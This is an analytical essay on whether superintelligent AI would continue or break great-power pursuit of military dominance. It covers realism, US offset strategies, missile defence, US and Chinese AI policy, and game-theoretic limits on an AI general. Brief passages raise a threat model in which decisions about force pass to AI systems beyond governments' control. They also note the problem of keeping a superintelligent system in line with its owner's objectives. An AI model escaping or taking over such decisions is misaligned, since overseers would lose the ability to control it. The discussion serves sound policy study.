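# Would superintelligent AI continue or break great-power military strategy?

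## What continuity and a break would each mean

Great powers, the few states strong enough to fight a serious war against any other, have long sought military dominance over their rivals. The rivals have usually countered by copying new weapons, building defenses against them, or joining forces. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, does not yet exist, but strategists already disagree about how it would affect this pattern. Some expect the same contest to continue with faster and less familiar tools. Others think superintelligence would settle the contest permanently, or replace it with something for which military history offers little guidance. Governments may have to act on one of these expectations before anyone can test it.

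### A rival months from superintelligence

Suppose intelligence agencies in Washington conclude that China is months from superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a similar scenario, in which Beijing is ahead of the American laboratories and close to AI that can improve itself. The United States could spend more to try to get there first, wait and then copy or steal the result, bargain, or harden its own networks and forces. It could also try to stop the Chinese project. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the strategist Karl Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats and information warfare as ways to do so. The targets might be laboratories, chip factories, power stations, the AI models themselves or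 the people who build them.

Mueller observes that states have already used or considered nearly all of these methods against one another's nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges nearly three decades later.

American analysts already discuss such measures in public. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that policymakers use a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describe missiles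 and bombs as the final and most dangerous option, after sabotage and cyberattack, although the headline makes the document sound like a call for air strikes.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which RAND, the American research institute, asked participants to advise an imagined president. Participants learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. Those who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants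 had the same options but disagreed about them because they expected different consequences from coming second. Six runs of a game show how some Americans reason about the problem, but they cannot show what a president would do.

The comparison with a rival's bomb also becomes uncertain here. A state that let its rival build nuclear weapons could, if it had the means, build its own and recover some safety. The main dispute is whether a state that came second to superintelligence would get the same chance. It might not even know that it had come second. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recalls that weather aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test in the days and weeks after the explosion. He expects no comparable sign of the first superintelligence.

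### The terms of the argument

The *balance of power* can mean either the distribution of military strength among states or the condition in which no single state can overpower the rest. The political scientist James Fearon explains in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that, before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to the enemy's. The relative size of its forces depended on population, economy and allies.

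*Deterrence* means persuading an opponent not to act. A state can do this by denial, which makes an attack look likely to fail, as when it buries a data centre under rock. It can also use punishment, which makes even a successful attack look likely to bring the attacker more harm than gain, as when it threatens to answer the data centre's destruction with missiles.

*Mutual assured destruction*, the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment, exists when each of two states could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other's cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability, and states protect it by hiding weapons, for example in submarines or on mobile launchers. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, this shared vulnerability changed what war and military superiority can achieve. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which he considers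 quite secure against invasion even though it has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy.

AGI and superintelligence are harder to define. CNAS defines AGI as a system that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Mueller also requires that the system can improve itself without help, which makes some of the expected explosive progress part of the definition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "superintelligence" for AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes it as exceeding human capabilities in every strategically important domain. That definition could include a system that is poor at tasks with little strategic importance, such as writing novels.

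Fearon doubts that any such phrase is a definition. He considers "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder for something nobody can yet conceive of, and thinks it more productive to begin with what superintelligence could not do. He has a point, because anyone who is free to credit the machine with any power that physics allows can win every argument about strategy. But people who list what a much more capable mind could not do rely on their own understanding of the problem, and they may miss a way around those limits.

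CNAS writes about AGI, and reasons for thinking that human-level AI would not bring dominance may not apply to superintelligence, which would be far beyond human level. Fearon, however, uses "AGI" for everything from current machine learning to superintelligence, and intends his argument to cover all of it.

### Aims, methods and limits

Three specific questions help in judging how AI, or any new military technology, would change strategy. Do states' aims change, meaning what they want from armed force? Do their methods change, meaning the weapons, organisations and kinds of threat they use? And do the limits change, meaning whatever stops a state from getting what it wants by force, whether that is retaliation, counter-weapons, hostile alliances or the difficulty of turning an invention into a working army?

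The answer to the third question determines whether the strategic order survives. A *strategic regime* is the set of lasting conditions that determine what states can gain by force or threats, such as mutual nuclear vulnerability. Military methods can change while the regime stays the same. Fearon credits drones with helping Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to stall Russian advances, but he regards such gains as nothing particularly new in the history of military technology.

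A state's aims can continue while the limits on how it can pursue them change sharply, so looking only at aims can miss a break. American governments have wanted to stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme both before and after it produced weapons, but using force became riskier once it had them. According to Fearon, the United States' advantage of thousands of warheads has given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim family give up its arsenal.

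For this reason, even a long record of states seeking dominance cannot by itself show that the order would survive superintelligence. The same ambition that led to stalemate under one set of limits could lead to conquest under another. The record of failed attempts is more useful, but its relevance depends on why they failed. If a rival survived because it had ten years to copy a weapon, that is little evidence about a technology whose owner could pull further ahead every month. Cases where a rival survived because it could retaliate are better evidence, provided that AI would leave its means of retaliation in place.

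Aims and limits are not wholly independent, though. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Rehman quotes, wrote that the chief purpose of the American military had so far been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The country still wanted to be safe, but it needed something different from its armed forces because the limits on force had changed. A change in limits may therefore lead to a later change in declared aims, so anyone applying the test should check which changed first.

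### Two forms of the continuation thesis, and three rivals

The *continuation thesis* is the claim that superintelligent AI would extend the existing pursuit of military dominance rather than create a new strategic regime. The thesis has a weaker and a stronger form.

The weaker form is *continuity of aims*, the claim that states would want from AI what they wanted from earlier weapons. Evidence for it is easy to find. For example, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a March 2026 White House document that describes American national strategy as achieving "global AI dominance". The phrase may cover markets as much as armies, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Continuity of aims also does little to settle whether superintelligence would break with past military strategy. Conquest is a traditional aim, so even someone who expects one state to conquer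 all the others with superintelligence can agree that aims would stay the same.

*Continuity of limits*, the stronger form, is the claim that whatever has stopped states from achieving dominance would continue to stop them. Fearon defends a version of it, arguing that AGI would not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability. Rehman thinks advanced AI would speed up and distort the dynamics of deterrence but not erase them. CNAS argues more generally that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail.

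None of them says that AI would matter little. Fearon expects it to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. In his argument, mutual vulnerability protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them on their behalf, and he accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from other countries. The stronger form could therefore hold between the United States and China but not for much of the world.

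Three rival views deny that things would go on as before:

- One state wins outright: the first to have superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all the others.
- A new kind of deterrence appears first: under what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and so nobody completes one.
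- Governments lose control of strategy: decisions about force pass to AI systems, or to the companies and small groups that run them.

These views depart from the continuation thesis in different ways. In the outright-victory view, states keep the same aims, but the limits on dominance disappear. In the sabotage view, a limit on dominance remains, but states would hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI systems during development, and would rely less on threatening cities after an attack. If states lose control and no longer make the decisions, asking what they want stops being a useful test of continuity. Rehman sees no nuclear equivalent to the problem of keeping a superintelligent system's actions in line with its owner's objectives.

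### What depends on the answer

The most immediate question is how hard to race. If the old limits hold, a nuclear-armed state that comes second loses wealth and influence but does not face conquest, so Fearon sees less reason to take costly or extreme measures to be first. If the first state wins outright, almost any expense and some appalling risks seem justified. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy for a government that cannot tell which is true. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without relying on winning the race for its safety. This is a sensible precaution if there is time to adapt to a rival's breakthrough, but it fails if there isn't, which is the case people fear most.

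Preventive attack depends even more than racing does on what leaders believe. Mueller argues that for deterrence, the real effects of AGI matter less than the effects leaders expect. So even if the stronger form of the continuation thesis is correct, a war could still start because one leader did not believe it.

China could have the same fear. Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and suggests that China may be thinking of "getting its retaliation in first". It would do this by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, perhaps starting only with a claim to collect customs duties. Ferguson largely infers this from China's position. Mueller points out that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then make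 better use of it, and CNAS finds that China's AI community does not treat AGI as its guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does. But Chinese commentators have noticed the American discussion. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, called talk of armed attack on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and reminded readers that both countries have nuclear weapons.

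Agreements would also need different levels of inspection. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. In the single-round version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet the two sides end up sabotaging each other. That result depends on the payoffs, and people who disagree about limits would expect different payoffs. If cheating could gain only a temporary edge, states can live with imperfect inspection because the injured side has time to respond, but if one successful cheat could end the contest, inspection has to be almost perfect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that this would be hard because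 civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking on one means looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

If governments might lose control of strategy altogether, an agreement that only divided power between them would leave out part of the danger. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, treat stability among competitors and meaningful human agency as dependent on each other. In their view, states need enough peace to build arrangements that keep people in charge.

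## The argument that states would go on seeking military dominance as before

The weaker form of the continuation thesis, continuity of aims, concerns only what states would want from superintelligence. The argument for it goes like this:

1. No state can be sure what its rivals intend, so great powers try to become stronger than their rivals in order to be safe.
2. They have used each major new technology for this purpose.
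3. They are now using AI for it.
4. They would therefore want from superintelligence what they wanted from earlier weapons.

The conclusion extrapolates from a past pattern that may not continue. It is more convincing if fear of rivals produced the pattern, because that fear would probably persist after superintelligence arrives. If the pattern comes mostly from American politics, it is weaker evidence about how other states, or the United States under different leaders, would act.

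Few writers state the whole argument. Two US Air Force officers, Adam Satterfield and Christopher Grimm, come close in *No, AI will not win the next war*, published in The Hill. They write that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not fundamentally changing great-power competition, but they are discussing drones and electronic warfare, not superintelligence. Ben Zweibelson rejects the idea in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article, arguing that the military must think about the existential dangers of AGI differently from how it thought about nuclear, chemical or hypersonic weapons. Yet he keeps the traditional aim of dominance, since he wants the "Free World" to win the AGI race.

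### Why fear of rivals would lead states to seek superiority

The first premise comes from realism, a school of thought that explains states' behavior mainly by their competition for power and security. Its central idea is the *security dilemma*. Suppose one country builds an AI system to find weaknesses in its own military networks. Its rival knows that the same system could find weaknesses in other countries' networks, and builds a stronger one. Both have spent a great deal and neither is safer, even if neither meant to attack.

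The political scientist John Mearsheimer draws a harsher conclusion in his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. He assumes that no world government protects states from one another, that every great power can harm the others, that none can be certain of the others' intentions, that survival is their main goal, and that they act rationally. He infers that the strongest state is the safest, and that great powers will therefore look for chances to gain power at their rivals' expense. Baripedia's *Structural Realism in the Modern World* contrasts this view, called *offensive realism*, with Kenneth Waltz's more defensive version. Waltz argues that a state that grows too strong frightens others into combining against it, so a sensible government stops seeking power once it has enough.

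Offensive and defensive realism both predict that armies will adopt AI, so its adoption is not evidence for one over the other. They differ about what a state does once it is ahead. Offensive realism predicts that the leader would try to widen its lead and keep important inputs, such as advanced chips, from its rivals, while defensive realism predicts that it would ease off if a larger lead would bring more hostility than safety.

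AI could make the underlying fear worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capabilities can't be counted the way aircraft or missiles can, and that attempts to measure them are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that the other was ahead. Rendall and colleagues also say that AGI might help to monitor arms agreements, or allow states to make commitments that they could not later break. Either would give states less reason to seek superiority, and their aims might change. But each side would first have to trust the AI that did the monitoring, and a state that is suspicious of its rival's weapons has reason to distrust its software too.

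Realism also implies a limit to how long states could go on seeking dominance as before. Mearsheimer thinks that dominance over the whole world is practically out of reach unless one state gains clear nuclear superiority, so great powers settle for dominating their own region. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies the theory to AGI and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite him when they write that a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, with hierarchy. Realists derive the rest of their theory from anarchy, so a state that sought dominance as they predict, and achieved it, would create a world that the theory no longer described.

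### The three American offsets

Examples that support the second premise are easy to find. OpenAI, in a paper on international security, says that merchants wanted the marine chronometer for navigation, and that it then let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies in a similar way. Such examples show that useful inventions end up being used in war, but not that states always wanted them for dominance. Anyone who picks inventions because of their military effects will also find military effects.

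The United States has sought military advantage more deliberately. Three times since 1945, its defence planners have adopted an *offset strategy*, a plan to counter an opponent's numbers or strengths with superior technology.

The first offset was President Eisenhower's response in the 1950s to Soviet forces that heavily outnumbered NATO's in Central Europe. His "New Look" policy relied on American nuclear superiority for deterrence and less on large armies, according to War on the Rocks. Under its doctrine of massive retaliation, which Njolstad (1994) dates from 1954 to 1960 in *In Search of Superiority*, the United States threatened to answer aggression with nuclear weapons. The policy saved money, and the Soviet Union did not invade, though nobody can show that the threat was the reason. As the Soviet Union became able to destroy American cities, the threat to start a nuclear war over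 a limited attack became less credible, and the Kennedy administration replaced massive retaliation with "flexible response".

Planners adopted the second offset in the 1970s and 1980s, when the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear numbers and still had the larger army in Europe. They turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union collapsed before a war between the two sides could test these weapons, and their most famous success, in the Gulf War of 1991, came against a much weaker opponent.

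The Hill dates the third offset to 2016, although Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had already announced the search for one in November 2014. It was meant to let American forces keep operating near China and Russia despite the missiles and sensors those countries hoped would keep them away. The Pentagon described it as a combination of technology, new ways of fighting and new organisation, with a large part for AI and autonomous systems. The first Trump administration largely dropped the name but kept investing in the technology. The strategy has not been tested in a war between great powers.

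American planners have repeatedly turned to technology, and they had chosen AI before companies were selling chatbots. But each time they were trying to make up for a rival's strength, whether Soviet numbers or Chinese missiles. A government that wanted only enough strength to deter an attack might have done the same, so the offsets fit defensive realism about as well as offensive realism.

### Nuclear superiority and the missile shield

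Nuclear weapons are a better test, because the theory of the nuclear revolution holds that superiority has little value once both sides can retaliate. A government that accepted the theory would have built a modest arsenal, protected it and built no more.

The United States never permanently abandoned the search for nuclear superiority, according to *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an essay in the Texas National Security Review. It reluctantly accepted equal numbers with the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and the 1970s, but kept spending heavily on accuracy, stealth and intelligence, which are most useful for striking an enemy's nuclear forces first. Njolstad follows American policy from Truman to the elder Bush and titles his conclusion "A continuous search for superiority". Whether to seek superiority is still disputed in Washington. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble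 and Ruiz (2026) argue against theorists who want another bid for it. That its supporters have to campaign for it suggests that not every American government pursues superiority as a matter of course.

Missile defence shows the same wish to escape vulnerability. In 1969 the strategist Donald Brennan added "mutual" to the Pentagon's phrase "assured destruction" because he wanted the acronym MAD. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts his argument that technology might force the United States and the Soviet Union to hold each other's people hostage for a time, but that American leaders should look for ways out.

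In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles. He asked scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and his Strategic Defense Initiative began research on interceptors and lasers, some of them in space. His successors narrowed the goal. George H. W. Bush redirected the work in 1991 towards defence against limited strikes, Bill Clinton gave priority to defending troops abroad against shorter-range missiles, and in 1999 Congress made it official policy to defend the country against a limited attack. George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted such systems for thirty years, and in 2004 his administration installed the first interceptors in silos in Alaska. It said they were meant to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against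 the missiles of major powers as well. He later named it Golden Dome, put its cost at $175 billion and presented it as the completion of Reagan's work.

Whether such a shield could stop a large attack is a separate question from why governments wanted one. Administrations of both parties pursued the aim for more than forty years, even after the Soviet Union, which had inspired it, collapsed. Its scope varied widely, however, and for much of that time official policy was that the shield was not intended to neutralise Russia's arsenal. Russia and China doubted this, as one would expect from the security dilemma.

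The programme's survival through the 1990s is awkward for realists. In an interview published by The Singju Post, Mearsheimer says that the United States was the only great power from about 1992 to 2017, so by definition there could be no security competition among great powers. Yet the United States kept an arsenal larger than deterrence required. *Rethinking the Bomb* quotes a 2003 RAND report that found that, beyond ordinary deterrence, the planned force was best suited to a pre-emptive attack on Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. Planners may have been preparing for the return of a rival, as an offensive realist would advise, or military programmes may simply continue after the fears that started them have faded.

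### What Washington says about AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, named after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reports. The commission can only advise Congress, but this is the clearest official American proposal to pursue AGI as a country might pursue a decisive weapon.

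The Trump administration soon adopted the language of dominance. Executive Order 14179 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the White House action plan of July 2025 presented AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, much as American governments had treated the space race and the nuclear build-up. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a September 2026 statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

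The military documents are more specific. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists its main instruments as seven "Pace-Setting Projects", orders to open up the department's data, and more computing power. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a passage that calls the change "a race" fuelled by commercial innovation. In April the air force released its own plans, which the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* presents as a way to maintain "air and space dominance".

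These documents leave little doubt that the Pentagon wants AI to give it military superiority. But they are mostly about quickly adopting AI that companies already sell or soon will, and a commander can want better targeting software this year without having any plan for superintelligence. The commission, by contrast, wanted a programme to reach AGI. Critics who treat these aims as the same make the American position look more settled than it is.

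### What Beijing says, and what it seems to want

The most interesting Chinese text is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng published on 21 January 2025 in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. Both work at China's National Defense University, which trains the country's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the military's first large computer wargaming system.

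Rong and Hu expect AGI to change warfare far more than mechanisation or information technology did. They fear that it will favour the attacker, making a first strike the best defence and creating new security dilemmas. They doubt that AGI could be the ultimate deterrent, because a state would weaken its own threat if it refused to let machines decide when to fire, and would place human lives in the machines' hands if it allowed this. They also ask whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. Still, they conclude that the form of war may change while its essence remains, since its purpose would still be to make an enemy submit. They end by urging readers to prepare for an adversary's surprise attack with AGI.

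The article's argument is close to the weaker form of the continuation thesis, and its reasoning would be familiar to any American realist. But a single article on page 7 of a newspaper doesn't establish a policy. Its English translator, who thinks Western analysts have neglected it, found no follow-up. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

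Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, research and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. He added that the military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. China's civilian "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese school of thought about AGI treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

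In a CNAS report of August 2026, Jacob Stokes considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the truth is a changing mix of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it may never become the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. Analysts disagree about China partly because the usual Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had quietly become central to Chinese strategy, but the translator of the PLA Daily article objects that much of his evidence fits general-purpose AI. Rong and Hu mostly use the English abbreviation, which suggests that they meant AGI.

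China may also be showing restraint because it has little choice. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. A government that cannot win a race to AGI has good reason to emphasise civilian uses of AI, such as in hospitals. Observers would need to see what Beijing did with plenty of chips to know whether its restraint reflects a lack of ambition or a shortage of chips. Outsiders also know least about China's defence sector, the most relevant part of the state. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little sign of a national Chinese drive for AGI, acknowledged that he could not see into that sector.

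### Whether conduct matches the talk

American actions do not fully match American rhetoric either. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip exports and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Offensive realism would predict tighter restrictions. Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but a state that believed the first to reach AGI would rule the others would be unlikely to sell its main rival the chips to get there. In early 2025 the administration also targeted all recently hired federal employees for dismissal, including, according to Rendall and colleagues, most of the government's AI staff.

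Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, thinks the department has used AI too little in the past. The largest investments in AI are private. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Their data centres may well give the United States a military advantage, but the companies are building them to win customers, not as part of a military plan.

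Critics of realism have a point here. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that the theory treats each state as a single actor and ignores what happens inside it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that much of the work behind the chip restrictions of October 2022 came from a few officials who had known one another at a Washington research centre and in the White House science office. They included a former researcher on existential risk. The article also reports that administration officials became more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and says the story that China is racing towards superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry,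 which gains from a competitive policy.

A realist can answer that lobbyists succeed when they appeal to a fear officials already have. That is plausible, and the domestic account doesn't refute the first premise. But it makes the forecast less certain, because a different coalition in Washington might want something different. It also suggests how a race could begin without either government planning one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to compete if it comes to believe the American story.

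### Other states, and the treaties that limited arms

The United States may be a poor guide to how other great powers behave. *Rethinking the Bomb* stresses how unusual its nuclear record is. Few countries have had less reason to fear conquest, yet none has spent more on nuclear weapons. It spent so much partly because it had promised to protect allies across two oceans, which takes more than the ability to defend itself. Britain and France built small arsenals and never tried to match either superpower. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and for decades kept a force far smaller than the American or Soviet one, although it is now expanding that force quickly.

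The Soviet Union fits the argument better. It eventually built more nuclear weapons than the United States and surrounded Moscow with interceptors. Russian talk about AI is just as ambitious. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Russia has not built anything like the American or Chinese AI industry since, so the remark is evidence of little beyond what its president would like. On this record, all the great powers have wanted protection from their rivals, but only some have sought it through superiority.

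Arms treaties are the most obvious difficulty for the argument. *Rethinking the Bomb* quotes John Maurer, who explains the agreements of the 1970s as part of the competition. In his account, American leaders raced in the technologies where they were ahead and used treaties to restrict the Soviet Union where it was strong. President Nixon hated mutual assured destruction but signed the agreements that enshrined it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States had no equal and no longer saw much benefit in it.

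If this explanation is stretched so that building a weapon and giving it up both count as seeking superiority, nothing a government does could count against the argument. The argument should be tested against cases in which a state gave up something it could have used to get ahead. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention that banned them and then secretly expanded its own programme, as a realist would have warned.

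The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces is harder to reconcile with a theory in which great powers want only superiority. *Rethinking the Bomb* lists the Pershing II, a fast and accurate missile that alarmed Soviet commanders, among the weapons with which Washington pursued superiority after it had accepted equal numbers. Under the treaty, Reagan agreed to destroy every Pershing II in return for the destruction of a larger number of Soviet missiles. The theory can account for his decision a year earlier at Reykjavik, where he let a much broader disarmament deal collapse because he would not limit work on his missile shield to the laboratory.

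## The argument that the old limits on military power would still hold

Continuity of limits, the stronger form of the continuation thesis, holds that states seeking dominance through superintelligence would run into the same obstacles as before. Two American political scientists make the fullest case for it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that ordinary wars would remain hard to win. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear-armed states would remain dangerous to invade. Both expect AI to bring real military advantages but doubt that these would let one great power overpower another. One argument could fail while the other held, since a state might be able to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's army and still not dare to invade.

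### A perfect general can still guess wrong

Weisiger divides the possible advantages of AGI into better decisions and faster ones. He draws on game theory to argue that better decisions would have limited value. An army that always makes the obvious best move is easy to predict, so armies in a hard war learn to vary what they do. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*, in which a player picks among several moves at random, with fixed odds. In his view, even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time against such an opponent.

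A small game with invented numbers shows why. An attacker can advance along a coast road or over a mountain pass. The defender has one mobile reserve and must send it to one of the two before learning where the attack will come. The attacker's chances of breaking through are:

| | Reserve on the coast | Reserve at the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attack along the coast | 20% | 80% |
| Attack over the pass | 60% | 20% |

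If the defender always guarded the coast, the attacker would always take the pass and succeed 60 percent of the time. The defender does better by sending the reserve to the coast at random, with probability *q*. An attack along the coast then succeeds with probability 0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), and an attack over the pass with probability 0.6*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.6, either route gives the attacker a 44 percent chance. By the same reasoning, the attacker should choose the coast 40 percent of the time, because any other odds would let the defender push the attacker's chances below 44 percent. This is the game's equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing its own odds. A superintelligent attacker would fail 56 percent of the time, as often as a competent human one.

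Randomising keeps the defender from being outguessed, but it doesn't protect against better weapons. If AI-designed weapons halved the attacker's chance of failure in all four cases, both sides should still choose their routes with the same odds as before, but the attacker would break through 72 percent of the time. Better surveillance would also help the attacker. If its drones could follow the reserve, it could wait to see where the reserve went and then attack elsewhere. The defender's best choice would be to stay on the coast, and the attacker would again break through 60 percent of the time.

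A real war involves thousands of choices, nobody knows each one's chance of success, and human commanders will not find the best odds. An AI that came closer to them could win far more often than it lost. Games with hidden information give some idea of how much more often. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes an AI for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the rank of enemy pieces. The AI beat the most decorated human player in the game's history with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, report that their program is significantly stronger than the best humans at a form of chess that hides much of the opponent's position. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, present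 an AI for a real-time war game that beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The second of those players still won 36 percent of the games, so Weisiger is right that a superhuman player can lose often. But the AI's advantage was still large, and a player can win most of the time even when there is no perfect strategy. The comparison with games does overstate AI's advantage in one respect, because games have fixed rules and a program can practise them against itself as often as its makers like, which nobody can do with a war. Weisiger expects an early military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit, because current systems solve problems impressively but also make basic errors of reasoning. That is a good reason to distrust the first such system in its first war, but a weaker one once its owner has had time to look for the blind spots.

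### The gamble of 1940, prepared defences and resupply

Weisiger's main historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come and sent their armour through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and diverted the forces they were sending into the Low Countries, they could have encircled the attackers. Weisiger writes that an AGI might find the best available gamble, but that the gamble could still fail.

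The example supports his opponents nearly as well. Germany did not have overwhelming material superiority, yet France fell in six weeks. If a good plan and a slow enemy response can defeat a great power that quickly, better judgment can matter a great deal even between well-matched armies. An AGI might reject more bad gambles, though it could not guarantee that the ones it took would succeed.

Weisiger's point about prepared defences is stronger. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide, support one another with different kinds of weapon and give up ground to gain time. An AGI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense." Fearon also guesses that AI would favour the defender once more than one state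 had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting would find them. But his guess doesn't cover the period before the defender has AI, when the balance of power is in most danger.

Weisiger concedes more about speed. He accepts that drone swarms might overwhelm local defences and that constant surveillance might leave defenders unable to hide, in which case the features that make offensives so difficult "might no longer pertain." But he argues that opponents adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jammers and nets. A weapon that gives one side a clear advantage also becomes the other side's most important target. Few systems survive long under heavy fire, so an army built around AI would need constant replacements and could advance only as fast as its suppliers could deliver them.

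Fearon suggests that the most important military effect of AGI may come from making a country's defence industry radically more efficient. That would loosen the limit that suppliers place on military power without removing it, because factories would still need metals, electricity, machine tools and time to build, and an enemy could attack them.

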